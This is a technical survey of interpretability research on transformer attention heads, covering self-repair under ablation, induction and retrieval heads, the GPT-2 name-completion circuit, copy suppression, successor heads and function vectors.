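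Larger models compensated less for the same damage. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models at the point where ablation had reduced the heads' direct contribution by 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model made up for the full loss and ended slightly above its original score, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost about 0.38 logits. One reason is that copy suppression lowered the score by about 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model had less suppression for ablation to remove.

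Backup heads still mattered in the largest model. When Gupta and colleagues kept selected backups from changing their output, the loss increased by about 0.30 logits. Yet the other heads' direct contributions changed by only 0.07 logits overall, perhaps because some heads responded in the opposite direction. The comparison covers a single task with sentences made from templates, so it doesn't show that larger models compensate less in general.

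Components also often oppose each other in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that layers partly reverse what the previous layer wrote in five of seven model families. When they removed a layer's output from the next layer's input, the next layer sometimes wrote in the direction of the missing output instead of against it. They caution that this could be a separate mechanism. GPT-2 doesn't show systematic reversal between neighbouring layers but still compensates on the name task, so reversal can't explain all self-repair.

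The weights don't change during an ablation, so any compensation must come from responses the model had already learned. Calling this compensation "repair" describes its effect on the output and doesn't imply that the model learned those responses to compensate for damage.

### What a small ablation effect means

If removing a head changes little, the model can produce nearly the same result on the tested inputs without it, but the head may still have a function. To find out why the effect is small, researchers can measure the head's output on those inputs, ablate the head together with possible substitutes, and check whether later contributions or the normalisation factor change when the head is removed.

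Rushing and Nanda are less worried about searches for circuits, which only need to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when the model partly compensates for their removal. But the model can compensate fully on a narrow set of prompts, so a search that uses only those prompts may miss an important head.

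The effect of removing heads also depends on the benchmark. "Garbage Attention in Large Language Models" removed 12.5% of the heads from two models, choosing those that attended most to the first token on MMLU. The table gives the scores before and after removal, as percentages.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight multiple-choice tests | 64.8 → 64.1 | 64.9 → 64.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.2 → 26.3 | 86.1 → 31.7 |
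| HumanEval (programming) | 34.8 → 34.1 | 75.0 → 54.3 |

Removing the heads barely changed either model's scores on the multiple-choice tests, but it cut the number of mathematics problems Qwen3 4B could solve by more than half. Similarly, a test on Wikipedia articles could easily fail to reveal the function of the Llama 2 head that is active on code.

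## How do heads find and copy earlier text?

A name, phrase or line of code that has appeared once in a text is likely to appear again, and a model that looks up what followed it earlier will predict it better. In small models, researchers have traced this lookup in attention heads down to the weights. They know less about the heads that find a fact in a long document, and most of the evidence about those heads comes from ablation.

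### The induction circuit

Suppose a text contains the tokens A and B side by side, and A then occurs again. For example, a model might split "Dursley" into "Durs" (A) and "ley" (B), and the text so far might be "Dursley met Durs". An induction head makes "ley" more likely as the next token, but it needs the help of a previous-token head in an earlier layer:

1. At position 2 ("ley"), the previous-token head attends to position 1 and writes a trace of "Durs" to the residual stream. The vector at position 2 now records that "Durs" came just before it.
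2. At position 4 (the second "Durs"), the induction head computes its query from the current token. The key at position 2 comes from the trace of "Durs", so the two match and the head attends to position 2.
3. The head's OV circuit copies "ley" from position 2 to position 4, which raises the logit of "ley".

If the match scores 6 and the other three positions score 0, position 2 gets about 99% of the attention. The procedure works for any A and B, even a pair that never occurred in training. It normally takes at least two layers, because in a one-layer model the key at position 2 contains no information about the token before it.

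Elhage and colleagues found this circuit in two-layer models without MLP layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour so they could look for these heads in larger models. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's logit.

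Heads can meet this definition in more than one way. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a circuit in which an earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position. The induction head then attends to the position right after the first A. This circuit works only in models that add position signals to the residual stream.

### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

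Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads, or heads with a similar mechanism, account for most in-context learning in large models. They used "in-context learning" to mean that models predict tokens late in a text better than early ones, and measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token.

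They followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, usually after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed during the same part of training. One-layer models developed no induction heads and very little in-context learning.

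The models' errors changed as we would expect from induction heads. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which had occurred before, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

This evidence is correlational. The models may have learned at that point to combine heads across layers in general, which would allow other mechanisms to form as well as induction heads. The large models also had only about 15 saved versions to compare, so the two changes may not have coincided as closely as they seem to.

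To test the connection more directly, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key included some of the previous token's key:

$$k_j^{\text{new}} = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps the weight between 0 and 1. With this change, the key at "ley" contains information about "Durs" without a previous-token head. One-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. Making induction easier was therefore enough to produce the improvement, although large models may also use other mechanisms.

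The strongest evidence comes from ablation. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared. Removing them from small models with MLP layers also reduced in-context learning, but part of the effect could come from interactions between heads and MLP layers. They did not run ablations on their largest models.

The evidence for those models comes partly from examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, some induction heads also match tokens by meaning. When the model is writing a German translation, one head attends to the English or French word to be translated next. Another works on lists such as "June grape: 1" and "purple snake: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, this head puts about 65% of its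 attention on earlier lines of the same type. These heads show that induction can go beyond literal copying, but a few selected examples can't show how much of the model's in-context learning depends on induction.

Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
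| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Their measure covers prediction in general. Learning a task from a few examples in the prompt is a narrower ability that also involves function vector heads, which carry a representation of the task.

### When copying appears in training

Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, so they couldn't tell how much the timing depends on chance. Baherwani and colleagues used ten training runs, with different random seeds, for each of five Pythia model sizes. They tested whether each model could complete a long string of numbers it had already seen once.

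All ten runs with 160 million parameters learned this, as did all ten with 410 million. Some smaller models never did. When a model did learn the task, the probability of the correct token jumped between one saved version and the next, but the timing varied widely between runs. Larger models learned it earlier on average. Even small models learned to complete a single repeated word early in training, so different kinds of copying can appear at quite different times.

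Different examples of the same task also depended on partly different heads. For each example, Baherwani and colleagues selected the 16 heads whose newly learned attention patterns helped most. In the 410-million-parameter model, two examples shared about 6 of these heads on average, compared with between 1 and 2 expected by chance.

To find out why the change is so sudden, the researchers trained small transformers on artificial tasks in which they knew where the heads should attend. In one task, the input was 16 random bits, and each output bit depended on three of them. The model's error fell in jumps as it learned one output bit after another. In one jump, two heads together began attending to the right three bits. When the researchers raised the attention scores of the correct positions, the model learned almost at once. Finding where to attend was evidently the hard part, since computing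 the answer from the right bits took little further training.

Longer inputs made this search harder. In a second task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With 512 cells per row, the model made no progress in 10,000 training steps, but with the same kind of help it began to improve after about 100 steps. Models with more heads learned faster on both tasks, perhaps because each head searches for a pattern separately.

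The right positions in these tasks are fixed, but an induction head has to find them from the content of the text, so its search may work differently.

### Retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that copy information from long documents. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model must answer a question about a sentence (the needle) hidden in a long, unrelated text. One needle was a tip to "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park" on sunny days in San Francisco.

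A head counts as copying a token if, while the model is generating that token, the head's largest attention weight falls on the same token inside the needle. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copies, then

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

If the needle has 10 tokens and the head copies 9 of them, the head's score is 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten positions for the needle in each. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score was at least 0.1.

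They tested models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families. In each model, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and fewer than 5% scored above 0.5. Between 45% and 73% scored 0. Some retrieval heads, including 12 in a version of Llama 2 7B and 36 in a version of Yi 6B, copied at least part of the needle in every test. Weaker ones responded only to certain phrases, such as "in Dolores Park".

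Further training mostly left these heads in place. A base model's retrieval scores correlated above 0.8 with those of its variants, including models trained to handle longer texts, chatbots and mixture-of-experts models. The correlation between model families was below 0.1. Wu and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the families were trained, but the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so even two training runs that differed only in their random seed could put the same function in differently numbered heads.

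Masking the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50 out of 100. Masking the same number of random heads had a much weaker effect. With only the strongest heads masked, models often gave part of the answer, such as mentioning the sandwich but not the park. With more masked, they made up fluent but wrong answers, such as going to the beach. When unmasked models made up an answer, their retrieval heads had mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink.

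The heads also matter outside this test. In Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, masking them lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%, while masking random heads made no significant difference. Masking them also lowered scores on mathematics and other questions when the model wrote out its reasoning, apparently because it could no longer refer back to details in the question, but made little difference when the model gave only an answer. Wu and colleagues suggest that in those cases it relied on knowledge in its MLP layers. That explanation is more plausible for general knowledge than for mathematics, where a model that rarely gets the right answer without writing out its reasoning has little accuracy to lose.

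The retrieval score doesn't clearly separate retrieval heads from induction heads. Once the model has written "eat a", an ordinary induction head could find "a" in the needle and attend to "sandwich", which would count as retrieval. The score therefore shows that a head helps to copy the needle, but not how the model first found it.

### Heads that find the relevant passage

A model often has to find a passage that answers a question without copying it word for word. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore scored heads by how much the tokens of the question attend to the relevant passage. For a question $q$ and a passage $d$, the score of head $h$ is

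$$\text{QRscore}_h(q, d) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{t_q \in q} \sum_{t_d \in d} A_h^{t_q \to t_d},$$

where $A_h^{t_q \to t_d}$ is the head's attention weight from question token $t_q$ to passage token $t_d$. In a question of two tokens, if one gives the passage 60% of its attention and the other gives it 20%, the score is 0.4. The score uses no generated text, so a head can do well even if the model would answer in different words.

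Zhang and colleagues averaged this score over 70 questions about long chat histories to choose the top 32 query-focused heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Only 8 of these were also among the top 32 by the copying score. Masking the query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the top 32 copying heads did much less damage. The copying heads had been chosen using the needle test itself, so the query-focused heads didn't have the advantage of selection data closer to the test. One possible reason for the difference is that the query-focused heads locate the passage before copying begins.

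The heads can also be used for search. Zhang and colleagues added up the attention that 16 heads gave to each passage, then subtracted the attention it got with a meaningless question ("N/A") to correct for passages that attract attention whatever the question. The table shows how much of the relevant material in long chat histories the method found with different sets of heads.

| Heads used | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
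|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 59.8% | 57.2% |
| All heads | 73.2% | 67.1% |
| 16 copying heads | 81.5% | 70.7% |
| 16 query-focused heads | 85.6% | 83.2% |

In Qwen, most of the advantage over the copying heads comes from the new score. Choosing heads with that score gave 79.7% when using the needle test and 83.2% when using the chat histories. In Llama, the new score and the switch to chat histories helped about equally.

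Giving Llama only the passages that its query-focused heads selected, instead of the full text, improved its answers by more than 10% on both the chat histories and claims about books. On a standard set of search tasks, ranking passages with these heads also worked better than having the same model write out a ranking, averaging 49.7 against 46.3. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, written rankings scored higher, at 51.9 against 50.1, but each took more than 200 calls to the model.

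### Training models to rely on retrieval heads

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used retrieval heads to improve a model's handling of long texts. They found the heads with Wu and colleagues' copying score. Their method, RetMask, gives each prompt to the original model and to a copy with its retrieval heads masked. It then trains the original to prefer its own response over the masked copy's.

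Masking any heads could produce bad responses to learn from, so the comparison with masking other heads shows whether retrieval heads matter here. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores out of 100 on HELMET, a collection of long-text tasks, with inputs of 128,000 tokens.

| Task | Before training | Other heads masked | Retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven types of task | 46.40 | 47.19 | 48.68 |
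| Writing with citations | 3.09 | 3.45 | 5.25 |
| Ranking passages | 13.73 | 11.38 | 18.16 |
| Recalling planted facts | 95.13 | 96.69 | 95.44 |
| Summarising | 27.81 | 34.62 | 33.45 |

Masking retrieval heads clearly improved citation and ranking, which require the model to refer back to particular passages. Summaries improved just as much when the researchers masked other heads, so that gain probably came from the training method in general. Among the alternatives, using a smaller model's responses as the bad examples gave the highest average score, 47.53.

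The gains are modest for Llama and smaller for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's average at the same length rose from 44.73 to 45.62, but masking random heads instead gave 45.86. Ma and Okazaki suggest that RetMask works best when a few heads do most of the retrieval, because otherwise the unmasked heads can make up for the masked ones. But they tested only four models, and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct gained more than Qwen3-8B even though its retrieval is spread over many heads.

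Some of RetMask's advantage over LongReward, a training method that uses a language model to judge responses, also came from using more data. With 10,000 examples each, LongReward raised Llama's score to 46.71 and RetMask raised it to 46.89. RetMask needed 294,000 examples to reach 48.68.

In Llama, training raised the average retrieval score of the masked heads, its intended targets, by 0.051, compared with 0.001 for the other heads. The training examples averaged fewer than 600 tokens, including the response, so the model improved on long texts without training on any.

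### Saving memory on the other heads

While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache. Wu and colleagues calculated that Llama 2 7B's cache takes more than 50 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. They suggested keeping the full cache only for retrieval heads, but didn't test this. They also argued that some ways of shrinking the cache make models less factual because they remove tokens that retrieval heads need.

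Later methods have followed a similar plan. DuoAttention and Elastic Attention keep full attention for the heads they judge critical, and let the rest attend to only some of the tokens. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, went further and gave the remaining heads linear attention, which doesn't keep each token's key and value. In its simplest form, it adds them to a matrix of fixed size:

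$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = S_t^{\top} q_t.$$

$S_t$ takes the same amount of memory however long the text is, but the tokens share that space and interfere with one another, so exact recall gets harder as the text grows. HydraHead uses a more elaborate version that can also discard stored information.

Tan and colleagues used activation patching and path patching to find the heads that matter for retrieval in Qwen3-1.7B, which has 448 query heads. They replaced a head's output with its output on a text that contained a different needle, while keeping later attention outputs fixed so that other heads couldn't compensate. By their criterion, 29 heads (6.5%) mattered consistently for retrieval, and 407 could be replaced. Most layers contained both kinds. Disabling the top 1% or so of heads made the model fail most needle tests, while disabling random heads did far less damage.

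They then kept full attention in a quarter of the heads, converted the rest to linear attention, and trained the model to match the original. Each row of the table uses the same number of full-attention heads but a different way of choosing them. The first two columns show accuracy at finding one needle in texts of different lengths. The last column shows the average score on harder tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming.

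| Heads with full attention | 16K–32K tokens | 64K–256K tokens | Harder tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same positions in every layer | 85.6% | 62.6% | 28.7% |
| Random within each layer | 87.1% | 65.3% | 27.9% |
| Random across the model | 59.4% | 33.0% | 26.2% |
| Most important within each layer | 91.1% | 65.2% | 31.9% |
| Most important across the model | 98.7% | 81.7% | 31.7% |

Choosing heads by function across the whole model clearly helped, but the poor result for random heads across the model shows that how the chosen heads are spread across layers matters too. With full attention in only an eighth of the heads, accuracy on the longer texts rose from 58.1% to 81.0% when every layer kept at least one full-attention head.

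Most hybrid models instead give whole layers either full or linear attention. Under the same training, the best such model for long texts found one needle in 85.0% of the longer texts and scored 19.8% on the harder tests. An improved HydraHead scored 87.5% and 31.0%. But HydraHead used more memory, with a cache at 16,000 tokens that was 35% of the normal size, compared with 25% for the layer-based model.

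After training on more than 15 billion tokens, HydraHead found one needle in 94.5% of texts of 256,000 tokens. The original Qwen3-1.7B found none at that length, and a version adapted to longer texts with YaRN found the needle in 40.2% of them. Head selection explains only part of this gain. In an early version that used the same head positions in every layer, changing how the full-attention heads handle word order raised accuracy on the longer texts from 3.0% to 40.6%.

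Converting heads to linear attention also lowered accuracy on mathematics problems, even though those heads had seemed to matter little for retrieval. HydraHead solved 52.8% of GSM8K problems, compared with 69.5% for the original model.

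## How do heads work together on a task?

The induction circuit needs only two kinds of head, but many tasks need more. In GPT-2 small, researchers traced the choice of a name through 26 of the model's 144 heads. Later work has refined or corrected parts of their account.

### Completing one sentence

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* calls this task indirect object identification and describes how GPT-2 small performs it. On 100,000 similar sentences, the model preferred the right name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time, by 3.56 logits on average. Researchers still use the task as a test case. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the same model got only 79.7% of prompts right, possibly because the scoring was stricter.

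A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. The heads do something similar. The table lists them roughly in the order in which they act.

| Class | Heads | Position | Attends to | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | First "John" | A record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | A signal that the name is a repeat |
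| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | "went" | The same kind of signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | Second "John" | A signal that steers later heads away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | "to" | "Mary" | A higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | "Mary" | A lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | Varies | Little, unless the name movers are missing |

The researchers worked backwards from the logits with path patching. They first found the name movers, which give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. To check that these heads copy names in general, they passed the vectors of many names through the heads' OV circuits. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

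Four S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") make the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John" by changing their queries. When the researchers patched in these heads' outputs from a sentence with three unrelated names, the name movers attended more to "John". The S-inhibition heads depend on the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads at the second "John".

In this circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output as a sign that "John" has occurred before. An induction head would normally respond to a repeated "John" by promoting "went", the word that followed it last time. Testing the heads only on repeated random text wouldn't reveal their role in this circuit.

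The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name is the repeat and one about where it first occurred. To separate them, the researchers patched in outputs from sentences with other names or a different word order. The difference between the two names' logits was roughly

$$2.31\,s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{tok}},$$

where each $s$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 if the signal is about an unrelated name. With an unrelated name but the original position, the formula gives 2.31, and the measured value was 2.45. The position signal therefore matters more than twice as much as the name.

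The researchers found the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They selected eight heads that contributed at least 2% after this ablation. Only four of these closely resembled name movers, and one attended mainly to the first "John" and copied it. The total of 26 heads therefore depends partly on the threshold they chose.

### How complete is the circuit?

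The researchers tested whether the circuit is faithful, meaning that it performs the task as well as the whole model, by replacing the outputs of all other heads with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. But a circuit of only 13 heads, without any backup or negative heads, came at least as close to the full model, so faithfulness alone can't establish which circuit better explains the model.

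The researchers also required the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage. If $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ the model, $C$ the circuit and $K$ any set of heads in the circuit, then

$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

should be small for every choice of $K$. The 26-head circuit did well when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, and the 13-head circuit did much worse. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09 logits for the larger circuit, or 87% of the original difference. It must be missing components that the full model can fall back on.

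If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating both names should mislead it. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they added an extra mention of "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The result fits their account, though they acknowledge that someone could have thought of this example without knowing the circuit.

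The circuit covers only attention. The researchers left the MLP layers intact, and the model couldn't do the task when they ablated every MLP layer after the first. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, they found that some of the heads that directly affect the answer don't attend to the two names, so a larger model may use a different method.

### What the position signal means

The researchers guessed that the position signal mainly records the distance between the two mentions of "John". In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that it instead reflects where the first mention is relative to "and". They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to approximate an activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. In layer 5, which contains some of the induction heads, ablating any of three features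 noticeably reduced the logit difference. All three were active on repeated words that had first occurred just before or just after "and".

This suggested that the signal records which side of "and" the repeated name was on. Kissane and colleagues tested the idea without the autoencoder, by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered sentences. One version changed both names and added filler text at the beginning and between the two mentions of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where zeroing the outputs is 0%. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved just 43%.

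This was easy to miss in the original study, because all 15 of its sentence templates joined the names with "and". The study correctly described the effects of the induction and S-inhibition heads, but it misidentified the information that passed between them.

### Copy suppression

The negative name movers make the right answer less likely. But in *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary web text and found that it usually corrects a common error. Given "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

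The head's OV and QK circuits both fit this description. McDougall and colleagues calculated the OV circuit's effect for every token in the vocabulary. For 85% of tokens, when the head attended to the token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. To test the QK circuit, they used the direction that predicts each token as the query. For 96% of tokens, the best-matching key was the token's own.

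They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the logit of the attended token, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. To measure how much of the head this explains, they used

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}},$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions differ from the original ones. If ablating the head's direct effect gives a divergence of 0.10 and keeping only copy suppression gives 0.023, copy suppression explains 77% of the head. The actual result was 76.9%.

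This is unusually strong evidence for a head's function, since it covers ordinary text and links the head's attention to its output. It doesn't explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in GPT-2 medium and, more weakly, in Pythia models, but they didn't work out the mechanism in those models.

Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair in the name task. When the name movers are ablated, the two negative heads have less to suppress, and this reduced suppression accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. The backup heads instead raise the logit of "Mary", and they attend to it more when the name movers stop copying it.

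### Successor heads

A successor head turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) tested for this by running a token's embedding through the first MLP layer, the head's OV circuit and the unembedding matrix. A head passes the test for "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher score than any other day. They repeated the test with numbers, months, letters and other ordered lists, and counted a head as a successor head if it passed for more than half of the tokens.

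They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. To see how one head could handle so many lists, they examined its input in Pythia-1.4B with a sparse autoencoder. The most important feature for a number was usually shared with other numbers ending in the same digit. A simple probe trained to read the last digit of numbers also worked on 94 of 102 tokens from the other lists, reading "February" as a 2, for example.

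The model therefore appears to store a token's place in a list partly separately from which list it is in. When Gould and colleagues combined the place of the Roman numeral "III" with the list of months, they got "March", although they hadn't used Roman numerals to learn how to separate the two. Nearly all the errors involved I, V and X, which are also letters.

The definition is narrower than the one for copy suppression. It covers only the OV circuit, so it doesn't show when the head attends to a number or a day. "Tuesday" also has to score higher than only the other days, not the whole vocabulary. The heads helped predict the next item in real numbered lists, but Gould and colleagues found they also perform other tasks.

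### Function vectors

If a prompt contains "hot: cold" and "tall: short", a language model can work out that it should complete "big:" with "small". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry information about the task itself. They proceeded as follows:

1. They gave the model many prompts with examples of one task, and averaged each head's output at the last token.
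2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer showed the task.
3. They ran a shuffled prompt again with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

If a head's average output raises that probability from 10% to 14%, it scores 0.04 on that prompt. Todd and colleagues averaged the scores over many tasks and selected the 10 highest-scoring of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. These heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs,

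$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^{\,t},$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads. The researchers then added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, at the last token of a new prompt. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and English–French translation.

| Prompt | GPT-J | With vector | Llama 2 70B | With vector |
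|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions the model could answer when given ten proper examples, so they show how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. With the antonym vector, GPT-J gave the opposite of a word after a phrase such as "The word 'x', means" 55.2% of the time, up from 1.5% without it.

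Later components apparently have to carry out the task that the vector specifies. To test whether the vector simply makes a set of likely answers more probable, such as the names of capital cities, Todd and colleagues constructed another vector that favoured the same 100 top words. For antonyms, accuracy without examples was 48.2% with the original vector and 4.8% with the constructed one. Adding a vector in the last layers, where few components remain to carry out the task, also had little effect.

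Some vectors can be combined by adding and subtracting them. The researchers added the vectors for "copy the last item" and "give the capital of the first item", then subtracted the one for "copy the first item", to get the capital of the last country in a list. The combined vector scored 60%, compared with 32% for a prompt with ten examples. The same method failed for antonyms, where it scored 7%, compared with 25% for the ten-example prompt.

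In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) find these heads with less compute than causal selection, using one forward pass. They select the heads whose output differs most from what the model's average attention between tokens would predict. The resulting vectors transfer tasks about as well as those from causal selection, but the two methods may still choose different heads.

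### Which heads carry in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, but the heads that produce function vectors are another candidate. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five.

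The scores are nevertheless related. Function vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads had similarly high function vector scores. Removing one kind of head may therefore also damage the mechanism that the other kind carries out. To address this, Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of function vector heads intact when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa.

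They then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in the prompt. In the smallest model, ablating either kind of head had a similar effect, but the difference grew with model size. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads did about as little damage as ablating random heads, while ablating function vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

The result was different on Olsson and colleagues' measure, which compares predictions early and late in a text. In the models below 160 million parameters, neither kind of head mattered much more than random heads. In those above 345 million, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads, although their lead shrank as models grew. Much of the dispute thus comes from using "in-context learning" for both predicting better as a text goes on and learning a task from examples.

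The comparison isn't entirely even. Function vector heads are scored on prompts with examples, the same format as the accuracy test (though with different tasks), while induction heads are scored on repeated random tokens. The ablation also spared only the top 2% of heads by induction score, so the ablated function vector heads may still have done some induction.

Induction heads also develop earlier in training than function vector heads. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Accuracy on prompts with examples began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising after the function vector heads did. Many function vector heads started out with high induction scores that later declined, but no induction head started out as a function vector head.

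Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction may help heads learn the more complex function vector mechanism. Alternatively, function vector heads may still perform induction but score lower on it because they also attend to tokens for other purposes. This second explanation fits less well with the finding that removing function vector heads with low induction scores hurts performance. The first doesn't explain why some function vector heads never showed much induction. Preventing induction heads from forming during training would test these explanations more directly.

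### Labels for kinds of thinking

"Copy suppression" names an operation that researchers can check in a head's weights. Labels such as "inference head" instead name a kind of thinking, which researchers choose before they look for the heads. Ablation can show that these heads help the model answer a group of questions, but not that the model uses a single operation to answer them all.

In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose eight functions based on cognitive science, including retrieval, knowledge recall, calculation and inference. GPT-4o split questions into 3,402 subquestions and labelled each with one function, and people checked the labels. The researchers trained a probe to predict the label from the heads' outputs, and called the heads that contributed most to its predictions "cognitive heads". In Llama-3.1-8B, the number of cognitive heads per function ranged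 from 59 for calculation to 139 for inference.

They then switched these heads almost completely off and compared the model's new answers with its original ones. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed similar.

| Heads masked | Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, recall | Qwen3-8B, retrieval | Qwen3-8B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.7 | 83.8 | 75.3 | 53.5 |
| "Retrieval" | 8.2 | 33.3 | 38.2 | 57.6 |
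| "Recall" | 75.3 | 38.4 | 71.2 | 30.3 |

In Qwen3-8B, each set of heads mattered mainly to its own kind of question, which fits the labels. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the "retrieval" heads changed more of the recall answers than masking the "recall" heads did. Perhaps the model needs the "retrieval" heads to refer back to any kind of question, in which case the label is too narrow. On another measure of similarity, the "recall" heads mattered more to recall than the "retrieval" heads did.

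Some labels failed the test. In Llama-3.2-3B, 80.1% of calculation answers stayed similar when the "calculation" heads were masked, compared with 69.7% when random heads were masked. A probe could detect a calculation question from the numbers in it, so the heads it relies on may not do the calculation. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a question may involve several functions and that a head may serve more than one.

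In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) chose heads by activation patching, which ties the heads' labels more closely to the model's output. They wrote short problems about everyday situations, such as one about a painting that is north of someone who then turns around. Changing "north" to "south" should change the answer, but changing the painting to a mountain should not. They called heads that carried the effect of the first kind of change "abstraction-sensitive" and heads that carried the effect of the second "content-sensitive".

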